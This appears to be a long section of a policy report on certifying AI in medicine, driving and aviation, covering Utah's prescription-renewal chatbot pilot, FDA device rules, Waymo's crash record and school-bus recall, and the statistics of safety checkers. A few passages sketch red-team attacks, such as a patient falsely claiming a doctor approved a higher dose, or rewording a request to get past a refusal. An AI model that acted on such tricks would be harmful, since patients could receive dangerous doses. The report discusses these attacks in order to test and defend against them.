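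Before the pilot, Doctronic had said that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). The lower figure is more relevant to the pilot, though it does not disprove that claim, because treatment plans and renewals are different tasks. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Reviewers may also agree with the AI too readily if they see its recommendation before deciding. Utah has started an independent review, which would be more informative if some physicians decided each case without seeing the AI's answer.

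Because these reviews use real requests, reviewers can estimate how often ordinary renewals go wrong. They are much less likely to find out what a dishonest or confused patient could obtain. For example, a patient might be able to get a larger dose by telling the chatbot that her doctor has already approved it. The first 250 patients may never try this, but a red team could test it in an afternoon. If it worked, Utah could require the system to check the dose against pharmacy records.

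On 20 April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, but the state declined. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a licensed physician was approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. That is a good safeguard for the first phase, but under the plan Healthesystems describes, patients in the second phase may take a drug before anyone has reviewed the renewal.

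### When software needs FDA review

Under the 21st Century Cures Act, some software that helps clinicians make decisions is not a medical device. To qualify for this exclusion, the software must work with ordinary medical information and must not analyse medical images or certain test signals. It must also advise healthcare professionals, who must be able to review the reasons for its advice independently. A chatbot that advises patients directly therefore does not qualify.

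The FDA issued new guidance on these criteria in January 2026. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes a commentator, Lotter, who says the guidance exempts some risk predictions that the agency would previously have regulated. He warns that a language model could still give a wrong recommendation that the clinician does not catch.

The exemption relies on clinicians to judge the software's advice, and the evidence on how well they do this is mixed. In the Kenyan trial, experts considered clinicians' responses to 716 of the 1,000 red alerts unjustified. Clinicians fully followed only 195 alerts, so in at least 521 of the unjustified responses they ignored some or all of the advice. The experts rated only 82 alerts as neutral or worse, so at least 439 of these responses were to good advice. Clinicians in the trial therefore often rejected good advice,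 but the trial provides little evidence on how often they catch bad advice, because only 42 alerts were rated as at least somewhat unsafe.

The FDA is still deciding how to assess generative products that count as devices. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative devices in November 2024 and generative mental health devices in November 2025. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on a discussion paper. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the discussion paper ranks products by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The expected evidence increases with both, whether or not the product contains a language model. For example, a tool that explains a hospital letter would need less evidence than one that changes a drug dose without supervision.

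The paper contains 26 questions and proposes no change in policy. The comment period closed on 19 October. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

### A cleared device with a conversational interface

On 23 December 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A clinician sets the treatment plan, including the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by typing or talking to the app, which then gives the next insulin instruction.

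The company describes UpDoc as the first FDA-cleared software to use "patient-facing large language models", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that the public FDA record does not identify any language model. When the company announced its clearance in June 2026, Innolitics could not tell whether the announcement referred to the version cleared in December or a newer one.

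The FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route, as substantially equivalent to an existing insulin-dose calculator. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The evidence consisted of software documentation and tests, a risk analysis, cybersecurity information, and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app without making dangerous mistakes. The approved plan for future changes requires every update to keep the dose calculation deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

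This design prevents the language model from inventing a dose, but the model could still misunderstand the patient. If she says that her blood sugar is 115 and the app records 150, the algorithm will calculate a dose for 150. The infusion pumps with key bounce had the same problem. A missed symptom could be worse, because UpDoc is supposed to stop giving insulin instructions and tell the patient to seek medical help if she reports one that her plan does not cover.

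Testers can measure this kind of error more easily than bad medical advice, because a recording shows what the patient said. If 100,000 patients each report one reading a day by voice and the app records one in 10,000 wrongly, it will record ten wrong readings a day. Showing at 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 representative readings without an error. The FDA's summary gives no such figure. It does require software tests of future changes to have a 100% pass rate, but passing a fixed set of tests does not show how often the app will mishear patients who have different accents, are in noisy rooms or slur their speech because of low blood sugar.

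Limbic, a mental-health company, sells another generative product without FDA authorisation, called Unpacked. According to Innolitics, Unpacked entered the market under an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets a maker collect much of its evidence after release and use it in a later application. Real use can provide a large, representative sample, but Limbic will also need a reliable way to recognise harm, because a patient who gets worse after a bad conversation may stop using the product.

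## Evidence on automated driving

Statistical validation works better for driving than for medicine. Automated taxis cover millions of miles a week, so even fairly rare failures show up. Failures are also easier to identify, because an airbag deployment is unambiguous, while doctors may disagree about whether a chatbot's advice was harmful. Decades of police crash records provide a benchmark for human drivers.

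### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Americans drove about 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the formula for failure-free running, the distance needed to show at 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse is

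n = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded in 2016 that test-driving alone could not show that automated cars were safe before they went on sale. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A test plan that allows for one death requires 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. No developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time.

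That is still true of a new car. The companies that have now driven hundreds of millions of miles drove most of them while carrying passengers, much as airliners build up their safety record in service.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Some of the counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

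| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
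| Injury, one vehicle behind another | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

Rear-end crashes fell the least and account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so they count those in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car.

Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police records and estimates of miles driven. They counted only passenger vehicles, left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high, relative to human drivers, as it is.

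About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raised the human figure to compensate, which favours Waymo. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries have no such correction.

The method has passed peer review. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used it in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* to analyze the first 56.7 million miles, dividing the crashes into 11 types. Outsiders can also repeat the newer analysis, because Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies each crash in the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

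### What the data cannot show about deaths

Waymo gives no separate figure for fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Even if none of the three most serious crashes had killed anyone, the 271.3 million miles would show at 95% confidence only that the fatal crash rate is below 1.1 per 100 million miles. That limit is about the same as the national death rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but their rate covers every kind of road and Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

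The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but a car could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare, lethal fault. There is a 58% chance that a fault that kills one person every 500 million miles, on average, would not have appeared yet. Such a fault would kill about 6,000 people a year if every car in America had it.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. These simulations show that the software can avoid mistakes people make, but they can't reveal crashes that only an automated car would cause, because the scenarios all come from human driving.

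### Is the comparison fair?

The cities where Waymo operates get little snow, so its record provides almost no evidence about driving in snow. The benchmark also isn't adjusted for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo looks worse than it should.

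Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the change from today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re of claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models. The comparison with recent models largely answers the objection about old cars, but the study doesn't answer the one about drunk or distracted drivers.

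Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, so fewer people are aboard to be injured in a crash. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by as much as crashes with injuries.

The journalist Hawkins reported that safety advocates have called the data incomplete. One gap is that Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Waymo has only three crashes in the serious-injury category, and two more would still leave a 91% improvement, down from 95%.

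Software changes are a more serious problem, because the totals combine every release. An earlier total was 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. The next 200 million miles added about 46, so the rate fell by roughly half, although the mix of cities may also have changed. Averaging across releases would also hide a recent increase in the rate. Waymo would normally expect one or two airbag crashes in five million miles. If a new release doubled the rate, the expected number would be about three, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

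Waymo responds that it checks each release against safety criteria before using it, and that the crash record shows over time whether this process works. This is reasonable, but it means the evidence for the newest release comes mainly from the company's own tests.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for school buses and then driving past them.

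According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved on. Neither the feature nor the prediction software had caused this behaviour before the release.

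Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a car in Atlanta drove around the front of a bus, passing close to children who were getting off, and then along its other side. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while studying a rise in such events. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December.

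Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week, so that is roughly one citation every 1.2 million miles, about as often as its cars have injury crashes. None of the incidents ended in a collision, so they didn't affect the crash statistics.

The update did not end the problem. By late November, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and wanted Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. Topka (2025) asked Waymo that month whether it would do so, in an email from NHTSA, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. By 20 January, the district's count had reached 24, Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless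 Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January. Its software then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

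In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and violations can go uncited.

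Human drivers also illegally pass stopped school buses. Austin's schools reported thousands of violations in the same school year, most of them by people, according to School Bus Fleet. These totals can't show who behaves better, because people drive far more cars in Austin than Waymo does. A fair comparison needs the number of times each group encountered a stopped school bus.

The same number would measure how well the repair worked. To show at 95% confidence that a car wrongly passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, Waymo would need 3,000 representative encounters without a violation. It tested its software with school buses in Austin in December 2025, but if a test consisted of 20 staged encounters, all without a violation, it would show at the same confidence only that the violation rate was below 14%. A deliberate search would find the weakness in remote assistance much faster,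 because a tester could give the car one wrong "No" beside a stopped bus and see whether it drives on.

### Scenarios and safety cases

New approval rules for automated cars depend less on mileage than on scenarios, which are descriptions of traffic situations that testers can reproduce. A scenario might specify a stopped school bus, an oncoming car and a child crossing, with a range of speeds and distances.

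In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. One set, UN Regulation No. 185, will bind the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. The other, a global technical regulation, is a template for other countries, including the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

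As of December 2026, the regulation is not in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the text on 30 July, giving them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The maker has to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The maker must also keep monitoring the vehicles after approval. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main requirements for scenarios, which must include normal driving, critical situations that need prompt action, and failures such as a broken sensor. The maker also has to state how it measures coverage of the operational design domain and what target it set.

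Road tests and in-service monitoring are both part of the evidence under the regulation, so Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, goes too far in saying that "miles driven is not evidence". A score on a set of scenarios, like an attack success rate, doesn't show how often the car will fail in real use. A maker that hadn't considered that a remote assistant might give a wrong answer could also have reached its coverage target without testing for it.

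The regulation sets no maximum crash rate. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, describes it as relying more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets makers choose how to define a competent and careful driver, and does not presume that any approach is better than another. Two makers could therefore meet the same standard with different benchmarks. Waymo's crash data alone would not show that its cars meet the standard, because the data compare them with average drivers rather than competent and careful ones.

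The European Union's 2022 approval rule for fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to document that a system is free of unreasonable risk. It also suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. It would take 750 million miles of failure-free driving at 25 miles an hour to show that a system meets this limit.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 likewise uses the standard of careful and competent human drivers and makes a company legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and implement the full system in the second half of 2027.

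The United States has no equivalent approval step. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards, as it did with the school buses. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. Inside Global Tech noted that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force in May 2026. The UN template does not automatically create one. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, but can decline if it explains why.

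American developers can also follow UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but prescribes no specific test or acceptable crash rate. It lists hazards and mistakes that the safety case has to address, and calls for indicators that would show if a claim in the safety case stopped being true. For school buses, the claim might be that the car stays stopped until the lights go off, and the indicator might be the share of buses it wrongly passes. This indicator could have revealed the fault in September 2025 without a crash. It would also have shown Waymo directly whether the November update worked.

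### Driving models that write their own plans

Automated cars have traditionally used separate programs to detect objects, predict their movements and choose a path. Developers are now also training generative models that produce a plan directly from camera images. EMMA, a research model that Waymo described in 2024, outputs the car's future positions as text.

This makes the evidence harder to use, except for the crash statistics, because a crash per million miles means the same thing whatever software is driving. When a car has a separate detector, engineers can test how often it misses a pedestrian, and that result still holds after a change to the path planner. In a single model, retraining for one situation can change behaviour in any other. The school-bus fault shows that this already happens when engineers change only one part. After each update, the developer would have to repeat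 the whole set of scenarios, and run each one many times if the model's plans are partly random.

### World models as test tools

A world model is a generative model that predicts what a car's sensors will record next. To use one as a simulator, testers give it a few seconds of real or invented driving. The driving software chooses an action, the world model generates the images that would follow, and the software reacts to them. This repeats until the simulated car crashes or completes the manoeuvre. The British company Wayve has built world models called GAIA, and in February 2026 Waymo described one that produces matching camera and lidar (laser-scanner) data.

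World models are useful for adversarial testing. A tester can generate a scene in which a child runs out from behind a school bus in fog, without waiting for it to happen on the road or putting anyone in danger. If the car fails in simulation, engineers can recreate the scene on a test track to check that the failure is real.

World models are much less reliable for estimating a failure rate. Importance sampling, for example, can't correctly weight a scene that a tester typed in, because nobody knows how likely that scene is in real traffic. If the world model generates scenes without a tester's input, their frequencies depend on its training data, which contain few examples of the rare events that matter most.

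Errors in the generated images can also produce many more false failures than real ones, as a judge model's false alarms can. If a car crashes on one real trip in a million, and the world model causes a crash on one simulated trip in 10,000 by making a vehicle appear from nowhere, about 99% of the simulated crashes will be false. Errors that hide a crash are harder to catch. If a pedestrian walks behind a parked van and the world model never shows them again, the car passes a test that it might have failed on a real street, and nobody has a reason to look at the recording.

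Simulated testing could also miss failures if a company trains its driving model and its world model on the same recordings. If those recordings contain no school buses with a broken stop sign, the driving model may react incorrectly to one, and the world model may never simulate one.

Regulators already ask manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has written guidance on how to assess them. For a world model, the most useful check would be to test it against real near misses that the developer kept out of its training data. Engineers could start the simulation a few seconds before each near miss and compare how often the simulated and real encounters turn dangerous. With 100 near misses, they could detect a large bias in those situations, but not an error that affects one scene in 10,000.

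## Which certification requirements could apply to generative AI

Regulators are still writing their rules for generative AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period for EASA's first proposed AI regulations closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses as of September. In the meantime, regulators can borrow requirements from rules they already enforce. Each requirement depends on an assumption about the product, and generative models violate some of these assumptions.

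### Limits on what the product may do

Aviation and medical-device rules both require more evidence when a failure could do more harm, so assessors have to know the worst thing a product could do. They can work this out for a prescription-renewal assistant that may only approve a listed drug at its existing dose or pass the request to a physician, but not for a general chatbot, because patients may ask it about anything.

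According to *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a proposal for assuring healthcare AI, Australia's medicines regulator requires developers of general-purpose models either to stop people from using the model for health support or to show that it is safe for that use. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) also counts advice outside a product's declared purpose as a risk, even when the advice is correct. Testers can check for such advice by asking for a diagnosis from an assistant built to explain a clinical trial's paperwork.

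In transport, a driving model belongs in the strictest grade because its errors can kill people. The right grade for a maintenance assistant depends on how much mechanics rely on it, and EASA wants the amount of assurance to reflect reliance as well as risk.

A declared operational design domain shows a regulator where the test results apply, but the system also has to recognise when it has left the domain. A car can often detect fog or check its position on a map, but a renewal assistant has more difficulty knowing that a patient is pregnant. Utah's agreement with a second company, Legion, requires the company's AI to pass the case to a clinician if it detects pregnancy, mania, suicidality or severe side effects, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. If the patient doesn't mention her pregnancy, the assistant may treat her as an ordinary case. Her medical record might reveal it,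 and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to such records for the Doctronic pilot.

Developers also need a way to write down the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* proposes a language based on tables, because EASA's guidance doesn't explain how to define the domain. The ways a patient might describe chest pain are harder to put in a table than altitude or visibility. For a language model, limiting what the product may do, such as which drugs it may renew, is more practical than listing what people may type.

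### Measuring how often it fails

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certification for AI and cites aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours as proof that such thresholds are possible. Aviation does not test software against that limit, so the precedent is weaker than the paper suggests. A hospital can still measure whether an AI assistant fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

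The regulator also has to specify which failures count. Legion's AI must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. It could meet both thresholds with 13 disagreements, even if all 13 were dangerous renewals. If none of the 1,250 is dangerous, Utah can say with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous renewals is below about 1 in 400. A separate limit on severe errors would be more useful than a higher agreement threshold.

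In transport, a measured rate is practical for ordinary car crashes but not for catastrophic aircraft failures, as earlier sections explained.

Shadow operation can supply representative cases without exposing anyone to the model's mistakes. It works well when each decision stands alone, as when a physician decides on a renewal as usual while the assistant records what it would have done. It works less well for a conversation, because the patient's next message replies to the physician, not the assistant. A driving model has the same problem, because if it would have changed lanes and the human driver did not, the recording can't show what would have happened next.

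### Independent attempts to break it

Refutation shows that independent testers followed a stated plan and that the maker dealt with everything they found. It doesn't require a sample of real use, so it suits generative models better than most of aviation's requirements. But the maker has to be able to fix what the testers find. Correcting a line of code can remove a vulnerability completely, whereas a model trained to refuse a dangerous request may still comply when someone rewords it. Testers should therefore try new versions of each attack after a fix.

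Utah already has evidence about Doctronic from both real use and adversarial testing. According to News From The States, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents by the time its medical board called for a suspension, but an outside red team had found potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage". Utah could require Doctronic to fix or justify each vulnerability before reducing physician review.

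### Requirements written for ordinary code

Structural coverage is almost useless for a generative model, as for any neural network, but it still suits the ordinary software around the model. Zhou divides generative AI products into a layer that enforces policy, a layer that manages the model, and the surrounding application. If ordinary code holds the list of permitted drugs and blocks all others, testers can check every branch of that code.

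DO-178C requires developers to trace code to requirements. Nobody can trace a language model's sentences to requirements in this way, but developers can trace an answer to the document that supports it. *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) criticises language models for giving safety engineers no way to validate the source of a recommendation, and says this violates DO-178C's traceability requirement. The comparison is loose, because tracing an answer to a document is different from tracing code to a requirement. Citing sources is still worth requiring, because a mechanic can open the cited page and check the answer against it.

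### Protection when the model is wrong

The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on the model's failure rate, because designers assume that the model will fail and add other protection. It is therefore one of the most useful requirements for generative AI, provided that the other protection can detect a bad answer and doesn't make the same mistakes as the model.

In a clinic, a fixed program can reject a dose above the maximum, but it can't easily tell that a patient's tiredness is a sign of heart failure. In a car, a separate braking system can stop for an obstacle, but sudden braking on a motorway can cause a crash. For systems with little or no human supervision, EASA's latest concept paper describes an independent "operational oversight system" that would emulate a watchful person, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. If the oversight system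 is also a learned model, it needs separate evidence that it works.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of machine-learning certification methods that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, monitoring during use and design restrictions each covered only some of the objectives.

### Changes and incidents after approval

Change control ensures that the product in use is the one the regulator assessed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many products depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. A regulator can solve much of this by requiring the maker to use a fixed, dated version of the model and run new tests before switching to another. The maker then needs a supplier willing to keep the old version available, or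 a copy it can run itself. The maker also has to control changes to the model's instructions and to the documents the model looks up.

Utah's rules address two weaknesses of incident reporting. Pharmacists learn which renewals came from an automated system, so they can connect a mistake to the product (Drug Topics, 2026). Legion must also report each month how many renewals its AI accepted and denied, which gives Utah usage figures. Incident reporting still works better for car crashes than for prescription renewals, because patients may not notice a mistake.

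| Requirement | What it can certify | Assumption | In a clinic | In transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour scaled to severity | The amount of evidence matches the possible harm | Assessors can identify the worst outcome | Yes, for a narrow product | Yes |
| Declared domain | Where the test results apply | The system can tell when it is outside | Partly; patients omit facts | Mostly, for place and weather; less for unusual events |
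| Target rate with a confidence bound | Failures are rarer than a stated limit | Representative uses, a reliable oracle and a fixed version | Yes, for modest limits | Yes, for common crashes; no, for aviation's strictest limits |
| Independent refutation | Testers carried out a planned search and the maker settled the findings | The maker can repair what they find | Partly; rewording may defeat a repair | Partly; simulators miss some failures |
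| Structural coverage | Tests exercised the code | The code determines the behaviour | Only for code around the model | Only for code around the model |
| Tracing to requirements | Each behaviour has a stated reason | Engineers can specify the behaviour | No; cited sources help | No; cited manual pages help |
| No catastrophic single failure | Another protection works when the model fails | That protection can recognise the failure and is independent | Yes for doses, less so for diagnoses | Yes for some hazards |
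| Control of changes | The product in use is the one tested | The maker controls every part | Only with a fixed model and documents | Only with a fixed model and documents |
| Shadow operation | Performance on real cases without acting on them | The model's output would not change what follows | Yes for single decisions, less so for conversations | Yes for detection, less so for driving |
| Incident reporting | Some failures reach the regulator after approval | People notice and report them | Often not | Usually, for crashes |

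### A prescription-renewal assistant

Suppose a company wants approval for an assistant that can either renew drugs on a fixed list at the same dose or refer the patient to a physician. The company defines a severe error as a renewal that could kill or seriously injure the patient. Experts review 3,000 representative renewals and find no severe errors. With 95% confidence, the severe error rate is below 1 in 1,000 renewals.

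Collecting the 3,000 cases could take almost four years at Doctronic's 2026 pace. Its AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests the company received from January to September, according to state data described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Even if experts had checked 600 completed renewals and found no severe errors, the upper limit on the severe error rate would be only 1 in 200.

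The experts also need to assess repeated renewals together, because each one could look reasonable even if the series is harmful. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated or less suitable treatment for months or years. The company could limit how many times in a row the assistant may renew a drug before a clinician sees the patient, and ordinary code could enforce this limit.

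A rate of 1 in 1,000 would still allow 100 severe errors in a service that makes 100,000 renewals a year. If the regulator wants no more than one a year, the limit has to be 1 in 100,000. The company proposes a checker, a separate program that examines each renewal and sends suspicious ones to a physician.

### What a checker adds to the claim

If the assistant makes a severe error in a share e of uses, and the checker misses a share m of those errors, the share of uses in which a severe error reaches the patient is

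e × m

Because m is the checker's miss rate on the cases that the assistant gets wrong, the calculation doesn't assume that the two fail independently. If e is 1 in 1,000, m can be at most 1 in 100. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300 real errors by the assistant, and the checker must catch all of them.

Two limits that each have 95% confidence are guaranteed to both be right with only about 90% confidence. To claim 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence overall, the company would need about 3,700 clean uses and 370 caught errors. The checker must also be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that misses only 1 error in 200 has a 22% chance of catching all 300. The errors must be new to the checker's developers, and the regulator must also limit false alarms, because a checker could otherwise pass by sending every renewal to a physician.

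Collecting the errors from ordinary use would take too long. If the assistant makes a severe error no more than once in 1,000 uses, the company would have to review at least 300,000 uses, on average, to collect 300 errors. If none of those errors got past the checker, the 300,000 uses would support the claim of 1 in 100,000 directly, without a separate test of the checker.

Adversarial testers can find 300 errors much faster, but not in the proportions that occur in real use. Suppose they find 297 renewals that break a dose rule and three that overlook a dangerous combination of drugs, and that the checker catches every dose error but misses 20% of the dangerous combinations. The checker would then have a 51% chance of catching all 300. If half of the errors in real use are dangerous combinations, it would miss 10% of real errors. The final rate could then be as high as 1 in 10,000, ten times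 the company's claim.

The company can avoid this by collecting 300 errors of each kind. If the checker catches them all, the proportions no longer matter. The overall miss rate could be above 1 in 100 only if the miss rate for at least one kind were too, and the checker would then have less than a 5% chance of catching all 300 errors of that kind. Ten kinds of error would require 3,000 errors. The errors within each kind also have to be typical of real ones, so very broad categories would bring back the original problem.

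Errors of a kind nobody has found are harder to deal with. If they make up 5% of real errors and the checker misses them all, its overall miss rate is about 6%, even if it misses only 1 in 100 of the others. That gives a final limit of about 1 in 17,000. If the unknown kinds make up more than 1% of real errors, the company can't guarantee 1 in 100,000, however well the checker does on the known ones.

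A certificate could therefore state that severe errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000 and that the checker caught every error in a specified test. It could give a rate of 1 in 100,000 only as an estimate that assumes errors in real use resemble those the testers found. The checker is still worth having because it may prevent far more harm than the company can prove.

### An aircraft-maintenance assistant

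An assistant that helps mechanics find the cause of a fault could leave an aircraft unsafe if its advice is wrong, even though it doesn't fly the aircraft. Such tools are appealing because they can save time. AirPro News' *webAI Frontline Cuts Aircraft Manual Search to 20 Minutes* (2026) reports that one product searches a 34,000-page set of manuals on a tablet without an internet connection, and cuts the search time for an engine change from 16 hours to 20 minutes.

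If experts review 3,000 representative troubleshooting sessions and find no advice that would make an aircraft unsafe, the upper limit on the rate of such advice is again 1 in 1,000, but here mechanics check the advice. To show that mechanics miss no more than 1 in 100 wrong suggestions, the airline could plant 300 in training exercises, and mechanics would have to catch them all. The test would need to include many mechanics, because one careful mechanic's results wouldn't show much about how well others perform.

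Mechanics may be more alert in an exercise than on a night shift. If the assistant gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers and a mechanic consults it five times a day, she will see it about once every 200 working days and get little practice in catching it. Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA (2025) worried that people would lose knowledge and skills if AI took over their tasks. The airline would therefore have to repeat the exercise after mechanics had used the assistant for a while.

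Planted errors also tend to be wrong statements, such as the wrong valve or torque setting. The omission of a required inspection may be harder to catch. *Building Trust in the Skies* notes that language models have no information about airworthiness directives (legally binding orders to inspect or repair an aircraft) issued after their training. The assistant needs to look up current documents, which a tablet working offline may not have. Ordinary code could block answers when the tablet's documents are out of date, and testers could check that code with structural coverage.

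One wrong answer could also disable both a system and its backup. If mechanics use the same assistant for both engines, they may make the same mistake on each, and the aircraft could lose both. Assigning a different mechanic to the second engine wouldn't help much if both mechanics follow the assistant. The airline could require one mechanic to work from the manual alone.

A regulator could reasonably approve the assistant as a search tool that cites the page and revision of its sources, with mechanics still responsible for following the manual. The airline would need much stronger evidence to use the same assistant's answers as a reason to skip a step.

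### Extending the existing rules

EASA and the FDA would mostly add AI requirements to their existing approval systems. EASA's first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan reports that a second proposal will apply these standards to particular parts of aviation. EASA expects the first proposal to maintain the current level of safety. Zhou's framework takes a similar approach to software testing by assigning tests to each kind of risk, including factual errors, privacy breaches and changes in behaviour after an update.

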